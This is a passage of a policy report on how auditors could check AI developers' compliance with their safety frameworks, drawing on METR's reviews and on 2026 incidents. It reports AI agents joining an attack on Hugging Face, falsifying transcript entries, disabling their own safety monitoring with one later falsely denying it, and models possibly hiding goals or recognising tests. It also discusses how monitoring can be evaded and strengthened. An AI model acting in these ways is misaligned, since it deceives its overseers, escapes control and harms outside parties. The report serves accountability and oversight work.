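The three systems provide mixed evidence on whether rules should be detailed. The European audits support more detail, because auditors were much more willing to fail a platform on a specific duty than on a vague one. New York's law shows that a precise measure can leave out most of what matters. Accountants have the most detailed standards but still produce many deficient audits.

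Part of the conflict arises because the European and New York rules specified different things. The European Commission wrote detailed rules on how to audit but left the duties on systemic risk vague, so auditors had good instructions for gathering evidence but little idea of what it should prove. More detail about what the duties meant would have helped. New York defined the measurement precisely but let employers decide when it applied, so more detail about scope would have helped there.

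Detailed standards also let reviewers identify a bad audit. PCAOB inspectors can call an audit deficient because the standards describe the evidence the auditor needed. The Comptroller's staff could recheck 32 companies because the law lists what those companies must do. Nobody can calculate a similar failure rate for European audits of systemic risk, because two reviewers could disagree about the same report without either being clearly wrong.

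Audits can be more detailed without using more numbers. *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, a response to the draft audit rules by the German think tank SNV, criticized numerical measures of the probability and severity of systemic risks. It recommended that auditors use scenarios to describe the risks in a standard way. Illinois could do something similar by requiring every developer to explain how its safeguards would stop a biology graduate who opens ten accounts. Auditors could then compare the answers without first agreeing on the probability of an attack.

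In July 2025 the Commission began to add detail to one of the EU's vague duties by publishing guidelines on protecting minors. According to Compact, a user's stated age is no longer sufficient by itself under the guidelines. EY had accepted stated age at Facebook and Instagram in 2024, under the related duty on advertising. The guidelines are not binding, and Compact writes that it is not yet clear how far the next audits will apply them. The 2025–26 audits are the first that can apply the guidelines to a full year, so they should give some indication of whether clearer duties lead to firmer conclusions.

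Illinois could make its scope rules harder to avoid without choosing any safety test. It could require a developer that claims to be below the computing threshold to file its count and explain how it calculated it. It could also require a developer that claims not to use an unreleased model extensively to report how much computing power that model consumed. New York does not require anything similar from employers who decide that its law does not apply to them.

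## Outside reviews of AI companies and their safety documents

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a completed outside review of whether it follows its own safety framework. The companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31 to hire an auditor, and none appears to have named one. AVERI (the institute Miles Brundage leads) and the AI Evaluator Forum both promote independent testing and auditing, but neither appears to have published a pilot compliance audit.

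The closest substitutes come from METR, a nonprofit evaluation group that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has worked inside OpenAI. METR mostly examines whether a company's evidence supports its claim that a risk is low, which is closer to an adequacy finding than to the compliance finding Illinois wants. But METR has already encountered many of the practical problems an Illinois auditor will face.

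### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted risk report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability.

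One of Anthropic's answers, that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, turned out to be doubtful. Such pressure can teach a model to leave the real reasons for its actions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had filed the signed checklist without asking for details would have relied on the doubtful answer.

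METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it could interview only one, whose account was not substantially different. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but much of its evidence consisted of Anthropic's own statements.

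Anthropic corrected the report during the review, and METR's list of significant problems shrank from six to three. The corrections improved the report, but they could also hide how weak the first version was. In 2026, METR began publishing its reviews of both the original and revised reports, and it recommends reading the review of the original first. Illinois auditors should do the same, because a developer that fixes its records during the audit may not have had good records during the year.

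METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognize many of the tests as artificial, and Anthropic had not analyzed in depth how this affected the model's behavior.

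Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities included a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt. Even if all 16 had said no from the start, the survey would be weak evidence. By the usual sampling formula, it would rule out only the possibility that more than about 17 percent of all staff disagreed, and only if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random.

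METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 percent of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 percent. If Anthropic picked the monitored sessions at random, a model that misbehaved in a single session would have escaped monitoring nine times out of ten.

In May, METR (2026) was much harsher about another part of Anthropic's case, the claim that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk even apart from that error. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

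An auditor of a release review can't rely on a model's later good behavior, because it doesn't show that the reviewers had sufficient evidence when they made their decision. METR's March review had a similar weakness, since METR's confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Working inside the companies

METR later had access to documents and answers from more than one company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it very resistant to the companies' security measures.

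In the summer, OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Three researchers, one of them from another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

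OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that selects the records for an audit can leave out important ones without meaning to. After METR described the gaps in a draft, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

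OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. A safety auditor would need to examine all of these. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that investigations also look for the root cause in a model's training and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work, and admitted that this could take weeks or months.

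METR had more time at Anthropic that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

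The same visit produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

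An Illinois auditor would have to decide whether the public sentence was accurate enough. It was defensible as a summary of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered more because the estimate was so close to the threshold of two. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable analyses of the capability index data, so two careful auditors could disagree about whether the company had passed the threshold. A framework could avoid some of this disagreement by naming the measure in advance and requiring the company to act when the upper end of the estimate passes the threshold.

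### Who controls what the public can read

METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. It still needs the companies to grant it access, and they have had considerable control over what it can publish.

| METR's work | Time and access | Company's control over the published text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | About ten weeks; documents, written answers, one structured interview | Could review it for confidential information | No changes |
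| Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks; documents and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and private information on how staff used them | Could redact their own information, or withdraw silently before approving its use | METR left out some supporting details without noting each one |
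| OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days; about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information | OpenAI limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks; internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

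Anthropic explained that the November redactions removed information that could help competitors move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Illinois auditors will need a similar table because developers there may also redact the published report, though the table will only show readers how much they have to take on trust.

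METR describes the four-company assessment as "not designed to provide robust accountability". It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It did both partly to keep good relationships with the companies. In August, METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident.

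A compulsory audit would remove part of this pressure, because an Illinois developer cannot stop the audit halfway or veto the report. But the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year, so an Illinois auditor risks losing its fee, a risk METR does not have.

### Scores for the companies' frameworks

An outside reviewer can assess a published framework without anyone's permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54 percent.

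The gap between the median score and the combined best was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined best was 75 percent. This should worry auditors, who are good at testing governance but can only test arrangements that exist. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic's documented an executive risk officer or similar position in detail. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision.

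Anthropic promised in its policy to commission a yearly outside review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". METR has instead reviewed the substance of Anthropic's arguments about risk, without systematically checking whether the company followed the procedures in its framework. Anthropic would need both kinds of review to learn whether it had kept its promises and whether those promises were enough.

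The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a framework, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a company with good practices it hasn't written down would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The scores cover frameworks from before California's framework duty took effect in January 2026, so they can't show whether the law led companies to make firmer commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

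### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). In that framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a high rating until it has put safeguards in place.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against hackers who misuse the model and, for large-scale internal deployment, safeguards against misalignment. The latter should catch a model that deceives the company's staff, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developers' intentions. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards and had therefore violated California's law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

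The Midas Project read the clause as applying to any model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said this was wrong but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported. OpenAI read the clause as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. OpenAI said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model.

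An auditor would first check whether the clause mentions autonomy in the version of the framework in force on February 5. If it doesn't, the most important evidence would be when OpenAI first wrote down its reading. A 2025 memo explaining the autonomy condition would support OpenAI. If the condition first appeared after the model received its rating, OpenAI would seem to have changed the rule to fit the model.

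The auditor would next need the results of any tests of the model's autonomy, and proof that the people who approved the release had seen them. Even under OpenAI's reading, a company that had not tested for autonomy could not know that the exception applied. Because the clause concerns internal deployment, the auditor would need usage records showing whether employees were using the model on a large scale before the release. The auditor should also check which safeguards were running, because OpenAI might have complied under either reading if it already had adequate monitoring for misalignment.

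OpenAI could also argue that the model never clearly reached the high threshold. In the safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as high-risk as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. This defense is weak because the same passage describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards", and a precautionary rating would be of little use if the company could skip those safeguards.

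If OpenAI did not record its reading of the clause earlier, an auditor who finds no autonomy condition in the clause should report a deviation. Otherwise, a developer could add an exception to any promise whenever the promise became inconvenient. The auditor should also report that the clause is ambiguous, because the ambiguity makes it an unreliable criterion. A court might decide differently, since Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law.

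The question came up again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. By then an auditor could have asked OpenAI for a written interpretation of the clause and tested whether the company complied with it, but Illinois will not require an audit until 2028.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

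On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do so, and that one later falsely denied it. In the first case, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled automatic alerts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

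According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both cases happened during internal programming work, and OpenAI did not class them among its most severe incidents. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describes the cause as unknown.

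A yearly test of the alerts would probably have missed the problem. If an agent turned the alerts off for three days, an auditor who tested them on one random day of the year would have less than a 1 percent chance of picking one of those days. Twelve evenly spaced tests would raise the chance only to about 10 percent. A computer that sent a harmless test signal through the alert system every hour, and notified a person when no alert came back, would reveal the failure within about an hour. The auditor would then check that this computer had run all year, that the agents could not switch it off too, and that someone had responded to its warnings.

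Sampling the log of changes to safeguards would probably miss one or two unauthorized changes among hundreds, and would certainly miss any that were never logged. Automatically comparing the monitoring settings with the last version a person approved would be much more reliable.

An auditor might also find an instruction that looks like an approval. If an employee told an agent to "fix whatever is blocking the build", a careless reviewer could accept that as permission to disable an alert. The framework or its procedures should therefore state that only a named person can approve a change to monitoring, and that the approval must identify the change.

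A yearly audit is better suited to finding the weakness that made the incidents possible. The agents had enough access to weaken the monitoring, and that kind of access often lasts for months. An auditor could list every person and agent able to change the monitoring settings, then try a harmless change from an ordinary agent's account. If the change succeeded, the control's design would be deficient even if no agent had yet abused that access.

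### Whether records from AI agents can serve as evidence

The false denial shows why an auditor should not trust an agent's account of what it did any more than a manager's. The agent may also have written the documents that the auditor would use to check that account.

METR estimated that agents had falsified some entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face attack. The falsified entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and METR found no sign of falsification on a large scale. But it couldn't rule this out, because skillful enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. At a rate of 7 percent, a random sample of 59 transcripts would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one with false entries, but an auditor who didn't check the transcripts against other evidence might still accept them all.

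Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to give most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had also taken part in the incident. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR did not notice them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. Auditors could reduce this risk by having models from two different developers read the same transcripts and then examining the passages where the models disagree.

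Agents' records can still be useful evidence when a separate record confirms them. For example, an auditor could compare the commands in a transcript with network logs that the agent has no permission to change. Records also need to be copied quickly, before agents can alter them. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Recording a hash afterward would not have helped, since a hash can only show that the file has not changed since the hash was made.

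Developers should send a copy of each log entry to separate storage as soon as the agent acts. An auditor who finds that agents can edit the only copy should not give reasonable assurance on any control that depends on that log.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Auditors also depend on people who will explain what the records leave out. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

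The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who had earlier helped develop safety cases for monitored AI agents, reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

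The public evidence does not show which account is right. The most useful evidence would be the messages to METR, the written rules in force when the researchers sent them, and any permission the researchers had. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But it could also apply a vague confidentiality rule mainly to people whose disclosures embarrass it.

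Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside reviewer. METR's first review of Anthropic relied on volunteers for its interviews, and nervous employees are probably less likely to volunteer. The Illinois Act makes this problem harder to fix because, unlike the EU's rules for platform audits, it does not clearly give auditors access to employees.

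Before the audit starts, a developer and its auditor could agree in writing on the subjects employees may discuss and the channels they may use. The agreement could also bar the developer from disciplining anyone for answering the auditor's questions within those limits. The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager present, and keep their names out of the working papers the developer can see. If employees refuse to talk or the developer insists on sending a lawyer, the auditor should disclose this in the report as a limit on the evidence.
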